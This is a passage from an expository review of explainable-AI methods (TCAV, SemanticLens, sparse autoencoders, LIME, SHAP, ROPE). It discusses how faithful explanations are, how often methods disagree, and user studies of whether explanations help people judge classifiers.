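3. Train a linear classifier to separate the concept's activations from the random ones. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept, is the concept vector *v*.
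4. For each image of a class, such as "zebra", calculate whether a small step along *v* would raise or lower the network's zebra score.
5. Report the share of the class's images for which the score would rise.

The quantity in step 4 is *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*, where *a* is the image's activations, *h* is the part of the network that turns them into a zebra score, ∇*h* gives the score's rate of change with respect to each activation, and *v* is the concept vector. If a layer has two activations, with rates of change 2 and −1, and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), then *S* = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. Because *S* is positive, stripes count in favour of "zebra" for this image. If *S* is positive for 80 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.8.

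Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images. They accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5, which would mean no consistent effect. The test confirmed that red matters for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra" in widely used image classifiers.

The score measures how many images a concept affects but not how strongly. A concept that raises the zebra score very slightly in every image gets the maximum of 1, the same as one that determines the model's answer. The example pictures used to define a concept may also contain more than the user intended. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because of the suits in the example pictures.

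TCAV doesn't require the user to understand the network, but someone has to think of a concept before it can be tested. For example, a developer could collect copyright tags and test whether a horse classifier relies on them, but would have no reason to do so without first noticing the tags.

### Labelling a network's components

SemanticLens starts by labelling a network's neurons, the units that make up each layer, rather than by testing the user's suspicions. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. For each neuron, SemanticLens finds the images that activate it most, crops them to the relevant part and passes them to CLIP, a separate model that represents pictures and text as vectors in the same space. It averages about 30 of these vectors to represent the neuron. A user can then type "palm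 tree" and find the neurons whose vectors are most similar to the vector for that phrase.

To audit a model with SemanticLens, the user writes one list of valid concepts for a class and another of unwanted ones. SemanticLens compares every neuron with both lists and calculates how much each neuron contributes to the class, using a method developed from layer-wise relevance propagation. A person can then inspect the neurons that match neither list, which can reveal concepts that nobody expected.

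Dreyer and colleagues audited a version of the ResNet-50 image classifier. For the class "ox", the model used neurons for valid concepts such as curved horns, but also neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people, which often appear in ImageNet's pictures of oxen. To test the effect of these unwanted concepts, the researchers generated images that contained them but no ox. With one concept at a time, the classifier's ox score separated these images from real ox pictures with an AUC above 0.98. With all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half of the images. The unwanted concepts can therefore push the classifier towards "ox" even when no ox is present, although real oxen still usually score higher.

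In each of the 26 other classes the researchers examined, at least one relevant neuron did not match a valid concept. The classifier used snow to recognise "shovel", children to recognise "screwdriver" and dark-skinned people to recognise "steel drum". This shows that such associations are common, but not how many mistakes they cause. The audit rated each neuron by its highest contribution to any test image, so a neuron that mattered for only a few images could still count as relevant.

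A second audit found that a network for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, relied heavily on reddish skin and blue plasters as evidence against melanoma, and slightly on rulers as evidence for it. The researchers removed the 40 of 512 neurons they had labelled with such concepts, but adding a red tint to images without melanoma still reduced accuracy on them by more than 20%. Only retraining on images with artificial plasters, rulers and red tints made the network much less sensitive to them. The network probably also represented redness in neurons that had other labels or none, so a list of labelled neurons can understate what a network relies on.

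The labels depend on how well CLIP's training covers the subject, so for the melanoma audit Dreyer and colleagues used a version trained on skin lesions. The user still has to decide which concepts are valid, and for melanoma they took theirs from a dermatologists' checklist. Labels are also less reliable for neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which they found were more common in smaller networks and in vision transformers, a newer design.

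### Dictionaries of learned features

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common in language models as well. Researchers therefore often describe a language model's activations in terms of directions, each a fixed pattern across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns a large dictionary of such directions from the activations themselves, without any list of concepts. It approximates each set of activations *a* as a weighted sum of dictionary entries,

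*a* ≈ *b* + Σ *c*ₖ*d*ₖ,

where *b* is a constant, *d*ₖ is an entry and *c*ₖ ≥ 0 is its strength. In a common version, training minimises

‖*a* − *b* − Σ *c*ₖ*d*ₖ‖² + λ Σ *c*ₖ.

The first term penalises inaccuracy, and the second favours descriptions that use few entries. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), *b* is zero, and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three times the first entry plus four times the second gives exactly (3, 4), with a total strength of 7. Five times the third entry gives the same result with a total strength of 5, so training favours the description with one entry. If the third entry is active mainly in legal texts, a researcher might label it "legal language", even if neither neuron responds only to legal texts.

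The user doesn't have to supply concepts in advance, but a person or another language model has to name the entries afterwards by reading passages in which each one is active. The name is a guess about what those passages share, and it doesn't show that the entry affects the model's answers. Researchers test for that effect by changing the entry's strength and checking whether the output changes. The dictionary also leaves part of each set of activations unexplained, and training it with a different size or λ can divide the same activations into different entries. Dreyer and colleagues studied individual neurons, but note that SemanticLens could label dictionary entries the same way.

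## How is a global explanation checked against the model?

A reader can't tell from a surrogate or a feature ranking alone whether it describes the model correctly. If the model is simple enough to read, researchers know what a correct explanation would contain and can check the surrogate or ranking against that.

### Models simple enough to read

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way on reviews of books and DVDs. They trained small decision trees and sparse logistic regressions, which add up weights for a few words, so that no classifier used more than ten words for any review. LIME picked up to ten words for each of the 400 test reviews in each collection. On average, these included more than 90% of the words the classifier used, for both kinds of classifier and both collections. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because a tree's prediction often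 stays the same when only one word is removed.

The test measures what LIME leaves out, but not what it wrongly includes. If a tree used four words for a review, a list of ten could contain all four plus six that the tree didn't use and still score 100%. The test also doesn't check whether the coefficients have the right size or sign.

A result on logistic regression is weak evidence about large networks, because logistic regression suits LIME's linear explanations, while a large network may respond to word order or combinations of words. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) checked their SHAP program against the exact answer for a linear model, and the two matched almost perfectly. This showed that the program worked, but they still needed another test for their neural networks and tree-based models.

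In larger models, researchers can test an explanation by making a known change and checking whether the explanation finds it. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* with GPT-2 Small, a language model that is tiny by current standards. They used SHAP to score the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by their influence on whether the model judged a sentence positive or negative. On pairs of nearly identical sentences, the scores' AUC was 0.792 for locating sentiment the researchers had added and 0.520, close to chance, for sentiment they had removed. Researchers can also train a model with a planted flaw, so that they know at least one thing a correct explanation should reveal.

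### The limits of fidelity

For an opaque model, the usual check is fidelity. Seppäläinen and colleagues, for example, used it to evaluate ExplainReduce on new cases. But fidelity, like accuracy, is an average over a particular set of cases.

Suppose a model diagnoses X-rays from the anatomy unless the image has a certain hospital's tag, in which case it uses the tag instead. Of 10,000 held-out images, 300 have the tag. A surrogate that reproduces the anatomy rule perfectly but ignores the tag agrees with the model on the 9,700 untagged images, so its fidelity is at least 97%. At a clinic where 40% of images have the tag, its fidelity can fall to 60%.

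More generally, if a share *t* of the images have the tag, and the tag and the anatomy point to different answers in a share *d* of those,

fidelity = 1 − *t* × *d*.

The 97% and 60% figures assume that *d* is 1. If the tag contradicts the anatomy only half the time, fidelity is 98.5% on the held-out images and 80% at the clinic. High average fidelity has the same weakness as high held-out accuracy, because a cue hardly affects either one if it is rare in the test data or usually agrees with the other cues there.

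Examining individual disagreements between the surrogate and the model can reveal the tag that the average hides. In this example, every image on which they differ has a tag. A realistic surrogate would make other errors too. If it also differed from the model on 7% of the untagged images, that would add 679 disagreements, and tags would appear in about 31% of all disagreements, compared with 3% of all images. A developer who looked through the disagreements might well notice the tags.

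Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured a similar loss of fidelity in small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They trained the networks to close brackets correctly in strings such as "([]){}", then simplified the part of each network that decides which earlier brackets matter. On familiar patterns of brackets, a version reduced to four dimensions gave the same answer as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often answered differently, so studying it alone would have led someone to underestimate the network. A different simplification would have led them to overestimate it, because it did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training.

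The same problem appeared in somewhat larger networks trained to complete Java code. The simplified networks matched the originals less well on other programming languages, but the match did not worsen on more deeply nested Java. The loss of fidelity therefore depends on how the inputs change, so a developer can't assume that a surrogate that stays faithful under one shift will stay faithful under another.

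### Why different explanations can be equally faithful

Two explanations can have the same fidelity but attribute a model's outputs to different features. In a proof in *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019), a model outputs "yes" whenever feature *x*₂ is at least zero. In the data, *x*₁ always equals *x*₂, so an explanation that outputs "yes" whenever *x*₁ is at least zero has 100% fidelity, although the model never uses *x*₁. If users would object to *x*₂ but approve of *x*₁, this explanation makes the model look acceptable to them. The surrogate that left out model A's camera mark was less faithful than this explanation because the lesion's shape matched the mark less closely than *x*₁ matches *x*₂. The more closely two features agree, the less fidelity can show which of them the model uses.

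The features don't have to match perfectly. Lakkaraju and Bastani show that an explanation without the objectionable features can have an error of at most

*L* + 2*r* + *a*,

where *L* is the error of the best readable explanation of the model. The second quantity, *r*, is how often the model differs from the best model that avoids those features. The third, *a*, is the fidelity lost by also keeping them out of the explanation of that second model. If *L* is 2% and *r* and *a* are 1% each, some explanation that never mentions the objectionable features has a fidelity of at least 95%.

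Explanations can differ even when they predict the same answer for every possible input. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They found 85 different parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone, with an average of about 536 logical interpretations per part. Most of these explanations were incompatible. A user who only wants to know what the network will answer can use any of them. The choice matters more to someone who wants to know how the network reaches its answer, for example to repair it. Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks, and they acknowledge that language models may be different.

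*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) similarly found, across 24 datasets, that ordinary models making the same predictions could have substantially different feature attributions, especially when one was based on trees and the other was linear. A surrogate is usually a different type of model from the one it imitates, so matching outputs are weak evidence that both rely on the same features.

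### How often explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree.

The researchers then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods, which measure how a model's output responds to tiny changes in the input. They used several measures of how far two methods agree on a prediction's most important features. Feature agreement is the share of these features that the two methods have in common, and rank agreement counts only the features that both methods rank in the same position. If one method lists income, debt and age, and another lists debt, income and age, feature agreement is 100% but rank agreement is 33%.

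On a classifier of news articles, most pairs of explanation methods had a rank agreement below 10% for the top 11 words. Feature agreement was somewhat better on the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, but those records have only seven features, so two random lists of five would share about 3.6 on average. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a feature agreement of 95% when both scored the same patches, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

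Explanation methods also disagree when applied to language models. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and a gradient method to rank the same sets of explanations for 10,880 examples. The two methods ranked the same explanation first only about 20% of the time.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that many methods compute different quantities, so their results need not match. Model A's camera mark, for example, had three different importance scores that were all correct. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between global explanations to similar choices about how to treat correlated features and features that act together. A developer who gets two different rankings should therefore first check that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and remove them in the same way.

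Most users have no such procedure. When Krishna and colleagues asked researchers and engineers how they resolved disagreements, in 86% of responses they described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they didn't know. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that methods that agree can all be wrong, so relying on what most methods agree on isn't safe either.

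### An experiment with misleading explanations

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether a faithful explanation could persuade people to accept a model they would otherwise reject. The model predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The researchers recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and asked which of 37 features the model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

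The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. It was 83% accurate on held-out defendants. They made it a readable set of if-then rules so they could also find out what people thought of the model itself. To explain it, they adapted MUSE, which searches for a short set of rules with high fidelity, so they could require some features in the explanation and forbid others.

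In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender included? | Jail and court history included? | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
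| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are imprecise, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference between 9% and 88%. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned race and gender. A warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, did not prevent the effect.

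The problem was barely visible in the fidelity scores. The explanation that revealed race and gender was only 0.7 points more faithful than the one that 88% accepted, a difference of about 56 defendants in a test set of roughly 8,000. A developer who preferred a slightly shorter explanation could choose the misleading one by accident. The researchers deliberately made the explanations misleading, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens. Developers can also deliberately build models for which explanation methods give misleading results.

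The other six students could query the model through MUSE, for example to see how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted it. This result suggests that users do better when they can choose what the explanation must cover, but six people are too few to establish that.

### Checks on shifted data

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion from problems like these in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They argue that a surrogate is always either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because a model with a completely faithful and readable surrogate would not be opaque. They would rather have experts verify a model's outputs. But a surrogate can be faithful enough for a particular purpose, and developers can learn more about its faithfulness than a single average shows.

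One way to check a global explanation is to measure its fidelity on cases from another place. In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) explained neural networks using data from one place, then measured the explanations' fidelity both there and in a second place. The networks predicted crime on bail, high school graduation and diabetes. The paper tested its own method, ROPE, alongside LIME and SHAP, whose global explanations were made with SP-LIME's selection method. The table shows fidelity in the original place and then in the new one.

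| Explanation | Bail | Graduation | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected LIME explanations | 79% → 64% | 68% → 57% | 81% → 69% |
| Selected SHAP explanations | 76% → 66% | 67% → 59% | 83% → 68% |
| MUSE | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| ROPE, one set of rules | 64% → 61% | 65% → 63% | 73% → 69% |
| ROPE, several sets of rules | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

The first three lost 8 to 18 points. On graduation, MUSE fell to 51% agreement, compared with the 50% a coin toss would reach with any two-answer model. ROPE lost at most 6 points. In the original place, it was also at least as faithful as the others when it used several sets of rules, but less faithful when it used only one.

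ROPE looks for an explanation *g* that still matches the model *f* after the most damaging small change to each case. It minimises the average of

max *ℓ*(*g*(*x* + δ), *f*(*x* + δ)),

where *ℓ* measures the mismatch and the maximum is over changes δ that alter a few features by a limited amount. For numerical outputs, suppose this average is at most ε. If someone then changes one feature within that limit, the explanation's output and the model's output will move by nearly the same amount, with an average difference of at most 2ε. A surrogate that ignored the hospital tag would do badly by this standard, provided that the tag was among the features.

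*Position* (2026) recommends testing under shifts that keep the supposed mechanism intact but break competing shortcuts. For the X-rays, a developer could collect images in which the tag and the anatomy point to different answers. A hospital can also measure fidelity on its own images. Neither test covers a shift nobody anticipated.

### Reported uncertainty

Developers can also rerun an explanation method and report how much the results vary. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that repeated runs of SHAP often gave almost the same scores but different rankings. If two features score 0.101 and 0.100, a tiny change can reverse their order, so a ranking without a margin of error can look more definite than it is.

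Retraining the model adds more variation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on breast cancer data and compared pairs of features that measure nearly the same thing, such as a tumour's perimeter and its area. Their order in the SHAP ranking flipped in 28% to 48% of comparisons. Each ranking could be accurate for its own model, but the variation is a problem for a scientist who wants to know which measurements matter in general, and for a hospital that reuses an old explanation after updating its model.

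Dictionaries of learned features also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries with 131,000 entries on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that only 30% of the entries were shared. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the entries that recur carry most of the information relevant to a model's predictions. A developer could therefore train several dictionaries and give more weight to the entries they have in common.

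Repeating the explanation measures only random variation. A surrogate without access to the hospital tag would leave it out every time, so close agreement between runs would be falsely reassuring.

### Changing the features directly

A more direct check is to change the features an explanation ranks highest and see whether the model's output changes. Balfaqih and Arief did this with six models that predict whether a shipment of medical supplies will travel by air. Setting the five features with the highest SHAP scores to their average values changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points on average. Doing the same with the top five LIME features changed it by 16.3 points, and with five random features by 4.7.

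An average value can be unrealistic, because most of the features record whether a shipment is going to a particular country and are always 0 or 1. The researchers therefore repeated the test with values drawn from real shipments, and the results were similar (19.3, 17.9 and 5.9 points). Both methods clearly found features that the models used. But beating a random choice of features is easy here, because 38 of the 47 features are countries and most of them barely matter. The test also doesn't show whether the order within the top five is right or whether each feature raises or lowers the prediction. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) changed features directly and found that neither LIME nor SHAP was fully reliable about the direction of a feature's effect.

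Someone who already suspects that a model relies on a feature can test this without an explanation. In the X-ray example, a developer could paste the hospital tag onto untagged images and count how many diagnoses change. The tag's rarity weakens fidelity as a check but doesn't weaken this test, because the developer can add the tag to every image. If the tag contradicts the anatomy in half of them, half the diagnoses will change, even though only 3% of the original images had a tag.

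The same test would show that the bail model uses race, since changing only a defendant's recorded race would change some of its predictions. It would not detect a model that relied instead on information correlated with race, such as a zip code. To detect that, the developer would have to suspect the zip code and change it as well.

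## Can people pick the better model from selected explanations?

Even an accurate explanation of a model is useless if people can't judge the model from it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations, and the sets of them that SP-LIME selects, help someone choose between two models when held-out accuracy favors the wrong one or neither. They experimented first with simulated users, which are programs that follow fixed rules, and then with real people.

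### Simulated users

The first simulation tested trust in single predictions, using the book and DVD reviews from the test of LIME's accuracy. The researchers labeled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features from the review changed it. The simulated user saw only the explanation, and distrusted the prediction if removing the untrustworthy features from LIME's linear model changed that model's answer.

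With LIME, the simulated user's F1 for identifying trustworthy predictions was between 91.8% and 96.7%, depending on the reviews and the type of classifier. A gradient-based method scored between 81.7% and 94.3%. A greedy method, which removes words one at a time until the prediction changes, scored between 45.0% and 58.1%. Part of LIME's lead over the greedy method comes from the simulation's rules. The greedy method doesn't show how much each word contributed, so its user had to distrust every prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word. The same rule applied to random explanations, and a random list of ten words has about a 6% chance of containing no untrustworthy words, which helps explain why they scored below 15%.

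The second simulation was about choosing a model. The researchers added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so it was a weak clue to the label. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both classes and no longer helped predict the label. The researchers then trained pairs of random forests until they found a pair with validation accuracies within 0.1 percentage points of each other but test accuracies at least 5 points apart. Each of the 320 validation reviews counted for about 0.3 points, so the two forests must have classified the same number of them correctly.

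The simulated user marked every artificial feature in the explanations of a few validation reviews. It then counted how many validation predictions it should distrust because of those features, and chose the forest with fewer. Over 800 runs, SP-LIME led to the better forest more often than any other combination of explanation method and selection method. Its advantage over randomly selected LIME explanations was largest when the user saw only a few explanations. The gradient method did little better than guessing.

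These results show that the explanations contained enough information to choose well, but the simulated user recognised every artificial feature, which a person might not. The researchers also kept only pairs for which validation accuracy did not help identify the better model. The repeated ImageNet tests showed that for many ordinary pairs, the model with the higher held-out score is also better on new data, so explanations have less to add. A 5-point gap is only 20 of the 400 test reviews, and the researchers trained forests until they found a gap that large, so luck probably produced some of the difference, and no explanation could predict that part.

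### Choosing between two newsgroup classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues based their experiments with people on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from internet discussion groups. The classifiers had to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. LIME showed that a classifier with 94% held-out accuracy relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. Removing the headers would not have been enough, because the classifier could then use the names of people who posted often.

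The researchers trained a second classifier of the same type after removing many of these features. They then collected 819 web pages about each subject to estimate performance in use.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who relied on held-out accuracy would choose the first classifier, which did only slightly better than chance on the new pages.

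The researchers then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each worker saw six documents with the two classifiers' explanations side by side, each at most six words long. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy method, and the documents were chosen either at random or by SP-LIME's algorithm. Each of the four combinations had 100 workers.

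The share of workers who chose the better classifier ranged from 68% with greedy explanations of random documents to 89% with SP-LIME. The other two groups scored 75% and 80%. With both kinds of explanation, workers did better when the algorithm selected the documents than when they were random. Most workers said they chose the classifier that used more meaningful words.

Even 68 out of 100 is well above the 50 that guessing would produce. The size of SP-LIME's advantage is less certain. Its group beat the next-best group by 9 points, but with 100 people in each group, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 19.

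It is also unclear how much of the success was due to the explanations, because no group saw the same documents without them. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study by Groce and colleagues, whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on 20 Newsgroups without noticing the problem. They add that many researchers had published classifiers for this task without realizing that they would not work elsewhere. So the documents alone would probably not have been enough. But Groce and colleagues' participants had a different task, so they can't replace a control group.

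All 400 workers judged the same two classifiers, so recruiting more would show more precisely how people judge this pair, but not how they would judge others. This pair was favourable because the researchers had made the better classifier by removing the words that look out of place in an explanation. The experiment also did not test whether workers would keep their choice after learning that the other classifier had scored 5.4 points higher on held-out posts, which a developer would know.

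Choosing the better of two models is also easier than deciding whether to release one. The cleaned classifier still misclassified nearly a third of the new pages, and a worker who correctly preferred it could not have learned that error rate from six explanations.

### Removing bad words

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers to improve the worse newsgroup classifier. Each worker saw explanations of ten documents, with ten words in each explanation, and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words.

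Ten workers did this in the first round, producing ten classifiers. The researchers showed each classifier to five new workers, producing 50, and repeated the step to produce 250. Three workers in turn contributed to each of the 250, together spending just under 11 minutes on it. Accuracy on the new web pages rose considerably, although the workers didn't know these pages existed. When an early worker had chosen words badly, later ones made up for it.

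Accuracy improved more when SP-LIME chose the documents than when they were chosen at random. Users removed an average of 200 words per path with SP-LIME and 157 with random selection. SP-LIME avoids showing the same features repeatedly, so its users probably had a wider range of words to reject. They also largely agreed on which words to remove, with at least half of them selecting 174 of the 200 and all of them selecting 68.

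Three workers who each see ten lists of ten words can together see at most 300 different words. Those using SP-LIME therefore removed at least two-thirds of the words they saw, and those shown random documents removed at least half. Removing every displayed word might have worked nearly as well, because an explanation lists the words that matter most to the classifier, and many of those were bad in this classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't test this, so it isn't clear how much the workers' judgement contributed.

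This kind of repair also works only if people can identify the particular words that form the shortcut, which they can't do when the shortcut is a house style, as in Verma's fake-news corpus.

### Huskies and wolves

In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used just 20 training photographs, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

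The participants were 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were on a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent readers judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

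| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change in the second row is unlikely to be due to chance. At least 13 students started to name snow and at most two stopped, and a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 0.3% of the time. The fall in trust is less certain. Its *p*-value is between about 0.016 and 0.09, depending on how many students changed their minds in the opposite direction, which the totals don't show.

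The students answered the same questions twice about the same photographs, and no control group did this without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the change came from looking again. Twelve students had already named the snow after the first look. Others might have noticed it on a second look without any explanation, especially since being asked again suggests that there is something to find.

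The students judged only a bad classifier, so the experiment can't show whether explanations improved their judgement or would have made them trust any model less. The second is a real possibility, because Papenmeier and colleagues' participants reported slightly less trust in a 97% accurate classifier when they saw faithful explanations of it. At least one student also named snow as a cue and still trusted the classifier, since three students trusted it at the end and only two had failed to name snow.

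This experiment did not use SP-LIME, because the students saw explanations of all ten photographs. The result is evidence about local explanations for a set small enough to need no selection.

In all these experiments, the bad cue was easy to recognise. Anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism and that snow isn't part of a wolf, and the simulated users recognised the artificial features by design. Flaws are harder to find when they look plausible or when nobody has told the user to look for them.

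### Predicting the classifier's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) avoided several of these problems in a later version of the husky and wolf experiment, described in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They tested whether people understood the classifier instead of asking whether people trusted it. Someone who has learned the classifier's rule should be able to predict its answers on new pictures, including its mistakes.

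The study had 242 participants in eight groups of about 30. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Six groups also saw a heat map on each of the five study pictures, made by one of six feature-attribution methods. One group saw no explanation. The last group saw maps of whatever stood out visually in the picture, which had nothing to do with the classifier, to check whether any map would help, for example by making people pay more attention. Nobody saw maps on the new pictures, because a map could give away the answer.

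The classifier was wrong on half of the pictures in the experiment, so a participant who relied only on recognising the animals would predict its answers correctly half the time. The table shows the average over the three sessions, calculated from the published scores.

| Maps on the study pictures | Correct predictions of the classifier's answers | Score relative to no explanation | Clearly better than no explanation? |
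|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 1.34 | Yes |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 1.22 | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 1.20 | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 1.15 | No |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 1.06 | No |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 1.06 | No |
| None | 61.6% | 1.00 | – |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 0.95 | No |

We can roughly estimate the size of the effect by assuming that each person either knew the snow rule and was always right, or went by the animal and was right half the time. On that assumption, about 23% of people found the rule without an explanation and 65% found it with Grad-CAM. Since the unrelated maps didn't help, the improvement must have come from what the Grad-CAM maps showed. This is much better evidence that explanations can reveal the snow rule than the original experiment provided.

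LIME was not one of the six methods. Occlusion is the most similar to LIME, since it covers parts of the picture and measures how the output changes.

Colin and colleagues also tried two harder tasks, with separate participants. In one, people had to learn how a classifier distinguished two families of leaves that can't be told apart by shape. Three methods clearly helped, though the best scores were only 1.13. Saliency was one of the two best methods on this task, although it had been one of the worst on the husky task. In the other task, people had to predict when an ImageNet classifier would confuse kit foxes with red foxes, and they did no better with any of the methods than with no explanation.

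The researchers suspect that the maps failed for the foxes because they show which parts of an image the classifier used but not what it detected there. A map that highlights the ears of both foxes doesn't show which ear shape indicates "kit fox". For the huskies, knowing that the classifier used the ground was enough. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, concludes that such maps are sufficient for finding biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones.

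Fidelity did not predict which methods would help people. Colin and colleagues measured fidelity by removing the pixels that a map ranked highest and recording how far the classifier's score fell. In the two tasks where explanations were useful, some of the methods with the highest fidelity helped people least. A map can highlight the pixels a classifier relies on and still be too scattered for a person to see a pattern.

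In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the husky and wolf task with concept-based explanations. Their method, also called VisionLogic, takes internal features that contributed to a prediction and blurs parts of the picture until each feature switches off, which shows what it was responding to. They compared it with two earlier concept methods, ACE and CRAFT, with 465 people spread over three tasks. Each task also had a group that saw no explanations and a group that saw maps unrelated to the model.

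| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

On the husky task, people with VisionLogic correctly predicted about 85% of the classifier's answers, significantly more than every other group, including people without an explanation (68%). ACE and CRAFT didn't help at all, even though the cue, snow, was simple. On the otter task, Geng and colleagues report that VisionLogic was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT but not significantly better than no explanation. On the fox task, every method again failed to help.

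Neither study asked people to choose a model. Someone who can predict a classifier's answers has understood its rule, but they still have to realise why the rule is bad. For example, a person who correctly predicts "wolf" for every snowy picture also needs to know that huskies often stand in snow.

### Selected explanations or a summary of the whole model?

There is little evidence on whether a selection of explanations like SP-LIME's or a model-wide summary better helps people judge a model. Studies that compare local with global explanations have conflicting results.

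According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), adding global explanations to local ones improved people's understanding in some studies, and in one also kept them from trusting the model too much. In other studies it only added work. The survey attributes the difference to the type of task. Global explanations helped when people judged predictions from columns of data, such as the risk of reoffending, where it's hard to see how each variable affects the outcome, but not when people could read a text and check the answer themselves. By this account, a global explanation might have added little for the newsgroup posts but more for a loan or bail model.

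In a study by Dodge and colleagues, described in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), local explanations were more effective than global ones at helping people judge how fair a model was, because they showed an unfair feature affecting a particular decision. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) makes a similar case for local explanations, which show how particular values of a feature change a prediction, whereas a global explanation might only list the feature as important. It tested several local explanations of biased models on non-experts and found that the better people understood an explanation, the less they trusted the model. Lower trust is appropriate for a biased model, but the study would have to include a fair model to show that understanding improves judgement in general.

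*NoMatterXAI* (2024) contains the recent experiment closest to Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment on choosing between classifiers. Its explanations show which changes to a text do not change the model's answer. Participants used them to compare three models with measured bias of 17.1%, 5.5% and 0.7%, and the paper reports that the explanations helped. However, the instructions defined bias, so participants knew what kind of fault to look for.

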